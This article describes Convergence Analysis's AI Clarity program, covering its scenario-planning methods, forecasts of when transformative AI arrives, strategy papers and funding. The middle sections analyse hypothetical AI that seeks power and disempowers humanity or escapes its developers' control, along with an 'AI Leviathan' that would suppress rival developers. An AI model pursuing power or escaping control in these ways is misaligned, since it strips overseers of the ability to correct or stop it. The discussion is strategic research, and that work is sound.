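# Convergence Analysis's AI Clarity program and scenario planning for AI strategy

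## What AI Clarity was and what it set out to do

AI Clarity was a research program of Convergence Analysis, a non-profit think tank that works on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. From early 2024, its researchers mapped different ways very powerful AI might arrive and asked which policies would work in each. They called this scenario planning and offered it as a complement to forecasting, in which people estimate the probability or timing of specific events. Most of the work appeared as posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk.

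### The organisation

Convergence Analysis began as a collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain, who worked on existential risk strategy from 2017 to 2021, published some of their findings and advised a few outside groups. The organisation's fundraising page, *Convergence Analysis*, calls this "strategy research" and mentions nuclear technology and bioengineering alongside AI. The organisation was small, with revenue of $251,000 in 2022 and $336,147 in 2023, according to *Program areas at Convergence Analysis*, an entry in Cause IQ's database of US non-profits. The entry gives 2018 as the year of formation and also lists work on pandemic defence and on models of competition between AI developers.

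The relaunch of early 2024 put AI at the centre. In *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, Convergence Analysis presented a team of ten, with backgrounds running from hardware and mathematics to ethics, and three programs. AI Clarity, which the announcement still called "Scenario Research", was to work out what the problem is. AI Governance would analyse specific policy proposals, such as a registry of AI chips, and AI Awareness would reach the public through a book and a podcast. (The organisation later gave its headcount as eight at the start of 2024 and nine at the end, so the ten may have included people outside the core staff.)

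AI Clarity had five main authors. Corin Katzke wrote on scenario-planning methods and on whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals of its own. Zershaaneh Qureshi reviewed predictions of when such AI will arrive. Justin Bullock, a senior researcher, also edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Elliot McKernon divided his time between AI Clarity and the governance program. The fifth author was Kristoffersson, the chief executive.

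The *2024 Impact Review*, which Convergence Analysis published in March 2025, reports a 2024 budget of $950,000, nearly three times the organization's 2023 revenue. Salaries and associated costs accounted for $768,000. Convergence raised about $800,000, of which $300,000 came from earlier commitments and $357,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the investor Jaan Tallinn gives to similar causes, contributed $87,000, and new individual donors gave $50,000. FLI supplied about 70 percent of the new money, mostly through a call for proposals on the concentration of power, which seems to be a different subject from scenario planning.

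### Scenario planning and the research agenda

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners describe several plausible futures, then check how each candidate strategy would fare in all of them. This might matter for AI because the right strategy depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it is a century away, society has time for a long research effort before it acts. If it is two years away, that plan fails, and drastic international action may be the only thing that helps. Scenario planners therefore check how much harm a strategy designed for one date would do if that date is wrong.

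In *AI Clarity: An Initial Research Agenda* (April 2024), Convergence Analysis applied scenario planning to AI. The agenda defines an AI scenario as a possible path of AI development and deployment, including both technical and social aspects. A scenario can be as specific as a year-by-year story or as loose as "transformative AI arrives as a collection of specialised services". The agenda divides the work into two activities, with seven steps in total.

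Exploring scenarios:

1. Identify pathways to plausible existential hazards.
2. Collect and review the AI scenarios that other people have published.
3. Select the key parameters on which scenarios differ.
4. Generate further scenarios by combining those parameters.

Evaluating strategies:

5. Collect and review existing strategies for AI safety and governance.
6. Evaluate how these strategies perform across the scenarios.
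7. Develop and recommend the strategies that best reduce existential risk across all plausible scenarios.

The seventh step is a search for robust strategies, ones that do acceptably in every plausible scenario even if they are best in none. Later in the agenda, the team also planned to tailor strategies to individual scenarios and to look for "intervention points", moments when a well-placed action could prevent a catastrophe. These aims can conflict. A crash program of regulation might be the best response if powerful AI is three years away, but a waste of political goodwill if it is thirty. Someone looking for robust strategies would rate the program poorly, while someone tailoring strategies would keep it ready and watch for signs that powerful AI was close. The agenda has no rule for choosing between the two approaches. Testing for robustness also requires someone to decide which scenarios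 are too implausible to include, and that decision is itself a rough forecast.

The team prioritized short timelines because it reasoned that a society with little time to prepare is in the most danger. Its definition of "short" varied. The relaunch announcement focused first on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in under 15 years, the agenda suggested "within, say, 10 years", and a March 2024 post referred to "the next few years". The difference matters for strategy because fifteen years is enough time to negotiate a treaty and build an agency to enforce it, while a few years probably is not.

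Convergence Analysis has a theory of change, or an account of how its research leads to results. Scenario research clarifies how AI might affect society, and governance research turns that into concrete guidance. The staff then take the findings to AI safety researchers, governments and the public. The organisation hoped this would bring more agreement on the main issues, better policies and better-directed funding, and that better decisions would in turn steer AI development away from catastrophe. The step from publication to decision looks the weakest. AI Clarity's main product was a series of blog posts on sites whose readers mostly took AI risk seriously already, so officials would have had to hear of the work some other way.

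The agenda also describes how the research could cause harm. Detailed scenarios might reveal a faster route to advanced AI or give careless developers useful technical details. Writing about how powerful AI could become might also attract investment and intensify the race to build it. To limit these harms, the team proposed to keep assessing the effects of its work, present risks alongside benefits, and publish general insights while withholding sensitive details.

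The first worry seems slight for a program that consisted largely of literature review and strategic analysis. The second deserves more attention, because a report that persuades regulators that transformative AI is close will also persuade investors. Withholding technical details does not prevent this, since the conclusion itself attracts investment. The agenda includes no test that would have let the team detect such an effect, although a staff of nine was perhaps unlikely to have much of one.

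### Why transformative AI was the milestone

AI Clarity built its scenarios around transformative AI (TAI). In *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* (March 2024), Convergence Analysis defined TAI as "AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society", and used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks. It chose TAI over the two concepts public debate mostly uses: artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people across all cognitive domains, and superintelligence, a system far beyond them.

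TAI is defined by the effects of AI, whereas AGI and superintelligence are defined by capabilities that can be tested in the system itself. A definition based on effects is useful for governance because governments care more about what happens to their citizens than about whether a machine counts as "general". Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, were also already using the term. The term also leaves open what form the technology will take, which suited a program that meant to compare many forms.

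TAI is clearly a better milestone than AGI when planning for narrow systems that could transform society. Suppose that no general system ever appears, but that separate narrow systems take over bookkeeping, driving, medical imaging, customer service and much of programming. A plan triggered by AGI would never start, even though the upheaval could be enormous. The TAI definition is meant to cover this case, as the team explicitly allowed that very capable narrow systems, or sets of specialised services, might transform society.

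It is harder to say when the narrow systems would have done enough, because the definition contains no number. The team used task automation as a measure, and suggested that TAI could transform society once "AI automates a large fraction of current tasks". Its sources disagree about how large that fraction must be. The researcher Ben Garfinkel proposed near-complete automation, and surveys of experts and the public tend to use thresholds of 80 to 100 percent of tasks. Google DeepMind expected that rapid social change might begin with what it called "Competent AGI", a system that performs better than at least half of skilled adults. DeepMind's figure measures how well a system does a task compared with people, while the others measure how much of the world's work machines have taken over. For example, a system could outperform the median accountant for years while most firms still employed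 accountants.

The word "all" in Convergence Analysis's definition is also a problem. An earlier definition that the team quoted, by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, required change broad enough to affect *most* important aspects of life and society. If the narrow systems replaced office workers in rich countries but left farming villages much as they were, that would probably meet the earlier definition, but it might not meet Convergence Analysis's unless indirect effects through trade and prices count.

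The definition of TAI has no upper limit. It covers both a world in which AI matters about as much as steam power and a world that a superintelligence has completely remade, though the two call for very different preparations. One commenter on the agenda objected to its comparison with the industrial revolution on roughly these grounds, calling "rivaling" a strong understatement and proposing "(vastly) exceeding". The program could fairly reply that its parameters exist to separate such worlds, but then the milestone itself shows only that a large change has happened.

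The other difficulty is timing. The team stressed that TAI would not transform society the day a laboratory built it, because companies would first have to turn the system into products and people would have to change how they work. It thought the delay could be short, since ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. It also thought that if TAI took the form of autonomous AGI agents, the pace would depend on the agents' goals and abilities rather than on adoption. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts everyone who used the chatbot at least once in a month, about one in eighty people worldwide, and doesn't measure how many of them now did their jobs differently.

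This distinction fits badly with the wording of the definition. If TAI is AI that *causes* irreversible change, then even a very powerful system is not TAI while it sits in a laboratory, and the date TAI is developed can only be identified afterwards. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoided this problem by referring to AI with the *potential* to cause such change, and Epoch by referring to AI that would cause it if widely deployed. The program's gap between development and transformation only makes sense on a reading like theirs. Whether strategists have until development or until transformation to act depends on the danger. Mass unemployment requires deployment, so the date of transformation matters there, but an AI system that escapes its developers' control could do damage before its release.

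### What the program published

The organisation's own list of AI Clarity's main outputs runs as follows:

- **February 2024:** *Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, on methods
- **March 2024:** the post defining TAI, and *Timelines to Transformative AI*
- **April 2024:** the research agenda, and *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-risk*
- **May 2024:** *Now THIS is Forecasting*, on Epoch's model for predicting TAI
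- **June 2024:** *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*
- **July 2024:** *AI Emergency Preparedness*, and the launch of the AI Scenarios Network, a group of more than 30 researchers
- **October 2024:** the Threshold 2030 conference on the economics of near-term TAI, with FLI and the forecasting platform Metaculus
- **December 2024:** *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*
- **February 2025:** the Threshold 2030 report and *Pathways to Short AI Timelines*

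In a review that was also an appeal for donations, Convergence Analysis counted ten AI Clarity articles and reports for 2024, totaling over 170 pages. The $950,000 budget covered all three programs, not just AI Clarity. In the relaunch announcement, Convergence Analysis had promised two major technical reports on scenarios within 2024. The two reports of February 2025, at 200 and 171 pages, may be the promised reports, published slightly late.

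### After March 2025

Convergence Analysis's March 2025 review is its last known statement about AI Clarity. It came with a warning that funding would run out in June. The organisation had raised $200,000 in January and February, and needed another $440,000 to reach the end of the year. Its attention had also shifted to the AGI Social Contract, which it described as its largest current initiative. That project grew out of the Threshold 2030 conference and is about how an economy should share income once machines do most of the work.

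It is unclear whether the money arrived or whether anyone formally closed AI Clarity. Convergence Analysis still existed as a legal entity after June, since Cause IQ shows its California charity registration as current in mid-July 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Convergence Analysis only as the charity receiving $66,000 on behalf of Modeling Cooperation, the project on competition between AI developers. The fund published most but not all of that round's recommendations, so a separate grant is possible.

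Only two of the five staff still list Convergence as their employer, both in undated forum profiles. Kristoffersson is listed as chief executive and McKernon as a researcher, and McKernon's newest listed post is the Threshold 2030 report of February 2025. Qureshi had left well before the money ran short. Qureshi (2026) wrote in *(Big reveal) Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast!* that a year of research on timelines from late 2023 led to a job as a researcher and writer at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and then to hosting its podcast. Bullock is now vice president of policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, according to ARI's *Team* page, and was already there by April 2025. Katzke worked at the Center for AI Safety before going to Harvard Law School, according to LawAI's *Corin Katzke* page.

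The AGI Social Contract project continued, and Deric Cheng, who had led the governance program, opened its essay series in April 2025 with *Forging A New AGI Social Contract*. In a later EA Forum profile, Cheng calls himself the former AI Governance Lead of Convergence Analysis. He still leads the project and is now director of research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the economic gains from AI.

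## Scenarios and the parameters that define them

AI Clarity's researchers built scenarios from strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy is best. Corin Katzke, who described the program's methods in a February 2024 post for Convergence Analysis, took the term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas. Common examples are the time until TAI, how fast AI improves as it nears that level, and alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make powerful AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. A scenario gives each chosen parameter a value. For example, "TAI arrives in five years and alignment is easy" is a scenario with two parameters. Planners often add a story to these values.

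Parameters can be continuous, such as the number of years until TAI, or discrete, such as the technical approach that produces it. Planners usually divide a continuous parameter into a few bands before combining it with other parameters, which can hide large differences within a band. For example, a band labelled "within ten years" includes both a world with two years to prepare and one with nine.

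Parameters also differ in how easily they can be changed. Katzke placed the relationship between general intelligence and agency (roughly, the capacity to pursue goals) at the least changeable end of the range, and the existence of international safety standards at the most changeable end. A parameter's changeability also depends on who is planning. The US government can change export controls on chips, but a think tank with nine staff has to take them as given. This complicates testing a strategy against fixed scenarios, because a strategy that works may change the scenario. For example, a treaty that slows AI development could extend the time left from five years to twenty.

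### The three-by-three grid

The simplest plans vary one parameter. The economist Antonin Korinek compared three timings for AGI: "business as usual", AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. The AI company Anthropic compared three levels of alignment difficulty and argued that its research would be useful at every level. Even in the pessimistic case, the failure of its safety techniques would help to convince others that the problem was insoluble. Katzke crossed the two sets to get nine scenarios, numbered in this grid:

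| Timing of AGI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is of middling difficulty | Alignment is very hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AGI soon ("business as usual") | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Roughly 20 years away | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Roughly five years away | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The value of delaying AGI depends on how hard alignment is, which is what Katzke meant by a combination effect. If alignment is easy, AGI may be good for the world on balance, and waiting another 15 years just postpones the benefits. If alignment is very hard, those 15 years might be the only chance to solve the problem or to agree not to build AGI. Taking each parameter alone, someone worried about AI risk might prefer later AGI to earlier AGI, and easy alignment to hard, but Katzke pointed out that these preferences don't imply that scenario 2 is better than scenario 3.

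The example works only if failed alignment is the main danger. Easy alignment would also help a dictator who wanted an obedient system, and five years is not long to prevent that. To capture this, a planner needs another parameter for misuse, and probably one for who gets AGI first. (The program kept to the original two when it later used a grid to rank governance strategies.)

### Three ways to handle too many scenarios

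Multiplying the number of values each parameter can take gives the number of possible scenarios. Two parameters with three values each give nine scenarios, and six such parameters give 729. Katzke thought planners could usually reason through at most about four to six parameters, and compared three research teams that had reached or passed that limit.

Hua and Belfield studied how well the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. They chose five parameters. The main input to AI progress, the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of leading developers each have three possible values. The fifth parameter, which covers what kind of actors the developers are and whether they compete or cooperate, has six. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. They assessed the law against each parameter separately, which reduced the number of judgements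 to about 18 but left out the effects of parameters in combination. For example, a regulator might cope with very fast development, or with a large number of developers, but fail when both happen at once.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, simplified the problem far less. They used 14 parameters with three or four values each, giving 15,116,544 combinations. (They count 47 values in total, but the factors they multiply add up to 46.) They reduced these combinations to four scenarios using General Morphological Analysis, a method for problems with many dimensions that are hard to measure. Usually, a small group of experts lists the possible values of every parameter, compares the values two at a time, and rules out pairs that could not occur together. The combinations that contain none of these pairs are the candidate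 scenarios.

Kilian and colleagues replaced the small group with a survey and used a computer for much of the rest:

1. They asked people working on AI, AI safety and security to rate the impact and likelihood of each value. They received 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood, then laid out all the values in a matrix, each against every other.
2. They removed invalid pairs, such as a value paired with itself, and gave each remaining pair the average of its two members' scores. AGI scored 0.74 for impact and a competitive takeoff (governments and companies racing through a fairly rapid improvement in AI) scored 0.50, so the pair scores 0.62.
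3. They looked for values whose ratings rose and fell together. Two broad groups appeared, one leaning towards slow or widely distributed progress and the other towards fast progress in a few hands.
4. They fed 1,120 pairs into k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into groups with similar scores. The user decides how many groups there will be, and Kilian and colleagues settled on four.
5. They matched each value to one of the groups and wrote a description of the resulting future.

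In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive. In "Accelerating Change", giant companies push AI forward faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many limited systems become powerful by communicating with each other. In "Emergence", AI makes a sudden leap within 20 years, during an arms race, in a secretive program outside the West.

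Katzke credited this method with separating plausible combinations from implausible ones, but it averages the scores of the two conditions in each pair, so it can't capture how they interact. Replacing a slow takeoff (impact 0.20) with a fast one (0.88) adds 0.34 to the impact of any pair, whether the other condition is strong international governance or an arms race. The clustering therefore groups pairs with similar scores rather than conditions that belong together, and the four futures run roughly from mild to severe. The likelihood scores aren't probabilities, since respondents gave 42 percent to advanced AI within 20 years, 66 percent to 20–40 years and 43 percent to more than 40, which adds up to 151 percent. Even with better scoring, clusters of expert opinion might not predict anything.

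A later project, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, brought human judgement back into the second step. It came from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that took part in Convergence's AI Scenarios Network. The think tank's staff cut 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, which gave 512 combinations. They examined pairs and triplets, discarded the ones that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types. This method can preserve combination effects because people consider the conditions together. But the staff also dropped futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They accepted that these futures were plausible but found the misuse cases more useful for policy. As a result, testing a ban on such models against the remaining scenarios would leave out the case in which the ban was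 unnecessary.

In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, Clarke and colleagues instead drew a causal map of 26 parameters, each with a smaller model inside it. The map shows how the parameters affect each other and the probability of an existential catastrophe. A planner can represent a strategy as a change to one parameter and follow its effects through the map, which works well for strategies that alter the scenario. But the map has to be right, because a missing connection could make a dangerous strategy look safe. Katzke doubted that such a diagram could capture anything so complex and unprecedented, and noted that safety engineers have moved away from simple cause-and-effect models for similar reasons.

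AI Clarity used none of these methods at scale. Katzke recommended starting with narrower questions that simpler methods could handle, and the team mostly studied one parameter at a time.

### When TAI might arrive

Zershaaneh Qureshi's March 2024 review for Convergence Analysis collected predictions from surveys, tournaments, prominent individuals and quantitative models. Most of the recent median predictions put TAI, or something close to it, 10 to 40 years away. In the largest survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A year earlier, the date in the same survey series was 2060. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gave a median 21 percent chance of AGI by 2050, compared with 46 percent for AI experts in the same tournament.

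Two of the forecasts came from models that estimate how much computing power TAI would need and when developers will have it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model drew on comparisons with biology and gave a median of 2052. Epoch instead imagined a perfect judge trying to tell a machine's scientific writing from a scientist's. The more computing power the machine has, the more text the judge must read before deciding, so Epoch estimated how much the machine would need to go undetected for a whole paper. The median was 2033. Epoch admitted that the extrapolation was shaky, since the same formula wrongly implied that the judge could identify existing models after a few words.

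Qureshi warned against treating agreement between forecasts as confirmation. Forecasters may copy each other, and for decades people have predicted that advanced AI was about 30 years away. Changing the survey's wording from automating every task to automating every occupation also moved the median date by more than 60 years. Qureshi told a commenter that the first list of individuals had leaned towards short timelines, and that the economist Robin Hanson, who expects human-level AI to take at least a century, was included to correct this. That was sensible, but because the individuals were chosen deliberately, their range of views is weak evidence of how common each view was.

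Qureshi concluded that short timelines (here, up to about 15 years) deserved serious research and real weight in planning. These problems do little to weaken that conclusion, because it requires short timelines to be plausible rather than likely.

### Whether AI will be an agent that seeks power

Katzke's April 2024 post for Convergence Analysis used agency as the parameter. It builds on an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that AI systems able to plan and to understand the world might seek power in ways nobody intended, and eventually disempower humanity. Katzke reduced this argument to two claims, that TAI will be agentic and that agentic TAI will seek power. Each claim may or may not hold by default, which gives four scenarios.

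If both hold, existential catastrophe may be the default result of building TAI. If neither does, advanced AI is more like a set of tools. If only one holds, the world either is full of agents that don't particularly seek power, or has mostly tools but any agent someone builds is dangerous. Katzke suggested strategies including not building TAI, developing defences against agentic systems, and focusing on other AI threats.

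The usual reason to expect AI to seek power is that money, computing power and survival are useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that some goals give an agent no reason to pursue these things. An AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be slower if it stopped to hoard resources. Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to keep its desires, leave less to chance and give itself more choices later, but the tendency might be slight. Katzke replied that developers won't pick goals at random. They will probably train AI on human data to do things that humans want, and power helps with many of those things. This seems a better argument than the one about random goals, but developers who can shape an AI's goals might also be able to steer it away from power.

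Katzke also questioned whether a superintelligent system would reason consistently enough to seek power. It might be a "messy" agent with competing impulses, which excels at familiar tasks and never considers a takeover. But an agent rational enough to see the benefits of being more rational might improve itself, so developers could pass the point of no return before they see any dangerous behaviour.

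The researcher Eric Drexler challenged the claim that TAI will be agentic, proposing that many narrow services could together do everything a superintelligent agent could. A translation service, for example, needs to know a lot about the world but doesn't need a long-term plan. Katzke accepted that developers could build TAI this way but doubted that they would, because a single agent might be easier to build for some valuable tasks and the first company to succeed could gain a large advantage. Agency therefore looks much less rigid than it did in Katzke's February post, because laws and markets can influence which systems companies build, even though the relationship between intelligence and agency may be fixed. So far companies have favoured agents, and the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes the AI systems of 2026 as already operating with high autonomy.

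### Seven pathways to TAI by 2035

Qureshi returned to timing in February 2025 with Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, which defines "short" as within ten years. Most of the report covers two mechanisms, compute scaling and recursive improvement. Compute scaling means training current kinds of AI with ever more computing power. Recursive improvement means that progress in AI makes further progress easier. This happens directly when AI systems do the research themselves, and indirectly when better AI attracts investment, advances science or spurs rivals to compete, bringing in resources for the next generation.

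Qureshi used four parameters: whether scaling hits a serious bottleneck, whether indirect improvement overcomes it, whether direct improvement begins, and how strong direct improvement is. Combining them in every possible way would give 24 scenarios, but Qureshi arranged them as a tree, asking each question only where the earlier answers left it open. Five of the routes he described reach TAI by 2035. Two more routes depend on a new approach to building AI.

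1. Straight Path: scaling keeps working and is enough by itself.
2. Rising Tide: scaling stalls, but indirect improvement gets it moving again, for example by paying for more chips.
3. New Spark: scaling stalls and indirect improvement can't rescue it. AI systems then take over enough research to maintain the current pace, and TAI is near enough for that to suffice.
4. New Engine: scaling stalls in the same way, but AI researchers speed progress up so much that TAI arrives in time even from far away.
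5. Dual Engine: scaling keeps working and AI-driven research accelerates progress as well.
6. LLM Hybrid: developers combine large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, with symbolic reasoning or new learning methods.
7. Intelligent Network: many narrow systems together become transformative, much as Drexler proposed.

Sceptics argue that developers will run short of data, electricity, chips or money, and that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Qureshi took these objections seriously but thought that TAI could still arrive by 2035, even without an explosion in capabilities, if AI-driven research offset the bottlenecks and kept progress at its current rate.

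Qureshi also argued that having several plausible routes should strengthen belief in short timelines. A commenter asked whether seven "plausible"s add up to a "likely", which depends on how likely the routes are to fail together. If three routes each had a 30 percent chance and were independent, the chance that at least one works would be about 66 percent. If the same shortage of chips would block all three, it would be barely above 30 percent. Several of Qureshi's routes share inputs. The report says that direct improvement would probably plateau without money and other resources from indirect improvement, yet New Spark and New Engine both assume that indirect improvement is too weak to overcome the bottleneck. It could still be strong enough to keep AI researchers supplied, but this requires a narrower set of conditions than the routes' names suggest.

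Qureshi agreed that probabilities would help and had tried to build a model, but small changes to the inputs produced very different results. Qureshi therefore left the model out and recommended the report mainly as a guide to the debate.

### The Threshold 2030 conference

Qureshi's scenarios end when TAI arrives in a laboratory. On 30 and 31 October 2024, Convergence Analysis and Metaculus brought economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston to consider how advanced AI might affect the economy by 2030. Convergence Analysis reported 25 experts in its review of the year and 30 participants in its conference report, *Threshold 2030*. They came from organisations including OpenAI, Google, the UN and the OECD.

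The organisers varied one parameter, the capability of the best AI systems in 2030. In the first scenario, the best systems are stronger versions of 2024's language models and still act only under human direction. In the second, they beat people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks but do poorly at combining tasks or handling a whole job, so they need oversight. In the third, they surpass people at all cognitive work and can replace workers in nearly every job. The first scenario now looks outdated, given the autonomy AI systems had reached by 2026.

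On the first day, participants wrote about life in each scenario. On the second, five groups drew causal diagrams for productivity, the spread of AI, inequality, developing countries and quality of life. One diagram linked the length of clinical trials to drug-testing rules and then to productivity. Metaculus ran forecasting exercises on both days, in which participants set the scenarios aside and used their own beliefs about AI progress.

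Participants broadly agreed that the effects would differ greatly between industries and countries, that wealth would flow to technology companies and owners of capital, and that slow adoption would limit the impact before 2030. They disagreed more about labour's share of national income. One side thought AI would make workers more productive and that large effects would take longer than five years. The other pointed to call centres and content creation, where AI was already starting to replace people instead of helping them. Most moved towards predicting a stable share in 2030, partly because it had stayed fairly flat when the internet arrived, but they were very unsure about later years.

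The written scenarios were much more dramatic than the forecasts. For the third scenario, participants imagined unemployment as high as 40 percent and governments paying everyone a basic income. Their forecasts for 2030 were 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians and a 2 percent rise in global unemployment. Convergence Analysis took the gap as a sign that participants expected AI to spread slowly even if its capabilities grew fast. Another possible explanation is that participants thought the third scenario unlikely by 2030, which would also lead to low forecasts. The causal-model groups did make predictions assuming the third scenario had come true, but those covered the measures in their own diagrams. The organisers would have needed a probability for each scenario, and forecasts of the same economic measures under all three, to tell the two explanations apart.

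## Theories of victory and the comparison of three governance strategies

To rank strategies across scenarios, a planner has to decide what counts as success. In a June 2024 post for Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock argued that AI governance should aim for existential security, which means making existential risk from AI negligible permanently, or at least until people have had time to decide carefully what future they want. A theory of victory, a term they took from warfare, combines a secure end state with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

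People who work on AI risk more often start from threat models, which describe particular catastrophes and how they could happen, and try to block each one. Katzke and Bullock compared this to learning chess by memorising every opening trap. Beginners often do better with an opening system, an arrangement of pieces they can set up without thinking much about the opponent's moves. Katzke and Bullock also worried that a defence against one threat could make another worse. For example, moving all AI development into one guarded government project would make models harder to steal but would give whoever runs the project enormous power.

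The chess analogy is weaker than it looks, because chess players have tested their opening systems in thousands of games, while nobody has secured a world against advanced AI. One reader complained that military theories of victory come from studying what failed in earlier wars, and that AI has no comparable history. Planners also still need threat models, because checking whether an end state is secure requires a list of possible failures.

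### Five criteria, and why a constant risk fails

Katzke and Bullock set five criteria for a theory of victory. The end state must be secure, and it must preserve humanity's options, so that a safe but oppressive or mediocre future doesn't become permanent. The strategy must be plausible and must guide action, which rules out hoping that some unforeseen technical barrier stops AI. The theory must also be robust, meaning it meets the other four criteria in all plausible scenarios.

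Convergence allowed a theory of victory to be a set of conditional plans, such as one strategy if alignment is easy and another if it is hard, which makes robustness easier to achieve. This reduces the conflict in the research agenda between robust and tailored strategies, but only if planners can recognise their scenario early enough to switch strategies.

Security is the strictest criterion. Katzke had explained why in February 2024, using a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe. If the risk stays at 1 percent, the chance of catastrophe is about 63 percent over a century and almost certain over a long enough period. If the risk instead shrinks by 5 percent each year, to 0.95 percent in the second year and so on, the annual risks never add up to more than 20 percent, and the total chance of catastrophe over all time is about 18 percent.

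A commenter replied that a constant risk is fine if it is low enough. If the average wait for a catastrophe were many millions of years, other projects would probably do more good than reducing the risk further. The commenter thought almost all the difficulty lay in getting the risk that low. Katzke accepted that this would count as a theory of victory, but doubted that reaching a low risk was almost all of the work. For example, nuclear risk may have been acceptably low after the Soviet Union collapsed, provided that it kept declining, which it did not.

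The commenter's arithmetic was right, since a constant risk of one in a million per year adds up to only 0.01 percent over a century. But the June post set a much weaker standard, an expected time to failure of "several hundreds or thousands of years". If the risk is constant and the expected time to failure is 500 years, the chance of catastrophe in the first century is about 18 percent.

### Three candidates and the nuclear precedent

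Katzke and Bullock looked for precedents in the history of nuclear weapons. They didn't count mutually assured destruction as existential security, because it works only while nuclear powers behave rationally. But two proposals from the 1940s resemble current ideas about AI. Niels Bohr sought an understanding between the US and the Soviet Union to avoid an arms race, and Albert Einstein wanted a world government. Bertrand Russell suggested that the US use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm, fighting "one or two wars" if necessary. Einstein objected that even a victory over the Soviet Union would require a ground invasion and leave Western Europe in ruins.

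An AI moratorium would use international agreements and controls on computing power to indefinitely prevent development beyond some threshold. If it worked, it would provide security and preserve options, since people could still use weaker systems and lift the ban later. But it would be harder to achieve than limits on nuclear weapons, which have few peaceful uses and require visible facilities. Advanced AI could cure diseases, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it. One reader added that better algorithms would eventually let a laptop run dangerous AI, so a lasting ban would have to cover personal computers too. The reader also thought that controls on data centres alone might work for 10 or 20 years. That would allow time for research, but it would provide existential security only if the research succeeded.

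The AI Leviathan is closer to Russell's proposal. A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, would stop everyone else from building TAI. The first developer could impose it, or several states could create it together. This could solve the enforcement problem, but a mistake in its design might be permanent. If people keep control of it to avoid that, a malicious or foolish person could misuse it. Katzke and Bullock also admitted that the plan doesn't specify who should build the system or how it would represent humanity's interests.

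They argued that a Leviathan isn't worth the risk when the first TAI is more likely to pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. This seems to be the wrong comparison. Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of going wrong and a moratorium has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. By this rule, the Leviathan isn't worth the risk, even though it would work 70 percent of the time. If a failed moratorium ends in catastrophe, the right comparison is between the AI's 30 percent chance of going wrong and the moratorium's 80 percent chance of failing.

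Defensive acceleration has no nuclear counterpart, because nuclear weapons can't stop an attack already under way, only deter one. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments would fund and reward defensive uses of AI, such as cybersecurity and protection against pandemics, and discourage or ban offensive ones. If defence stayed ahead indefinitely, humanity would be secure without giving up any technology for good. But companies follow profit, and it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will mostly help attackers or defenders. Another reader argued that attackers always have the advantage in software. Katzke and Bullock thought defensive acceleration might work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

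Convergence Analysis didn't choose between the three strategies, and asked people in AI governance to state which theory of victory they favoured. Until one was clearly best, it preferred actions that would help several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk. But awareness of how powerful AI could become might also lead a government to start a race to build it.

### The three strategies and their grid

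Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, moved from distant end states to policies that governments could adopt soon. Their three strategies roughly match the three theories of victory:

- Cooperative Development uses national and international regulation to give trustworthy developers a lead. They use it to build defensive AI and spread it through society before dangerous AI becomes common. No single actor dominates. Buterin and Anthropic are among those the paper lists as supporters.
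- Strategic Advantage means that the US or a group of allies takes control of its AI laboratories, formally or in practice, and races to build aligned TAI first. It then uses its lead to hold off rivals and rogue actors. The paper's main examples are the writers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Samuel Hammond.
- Global Moratorium uses international limits on chips and large training runs to slow or halt AI above a certain capability. Governments would lift it once they had adequate safeguards. Supporters include the campaign group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

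The paper compares the strategies along two axes. One is the time until TAI, which is short if under 5 years, medium if 5 to 20 and long if over 20. TAI here means a system that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Unlike the program's usual definition, this one is based on capability.

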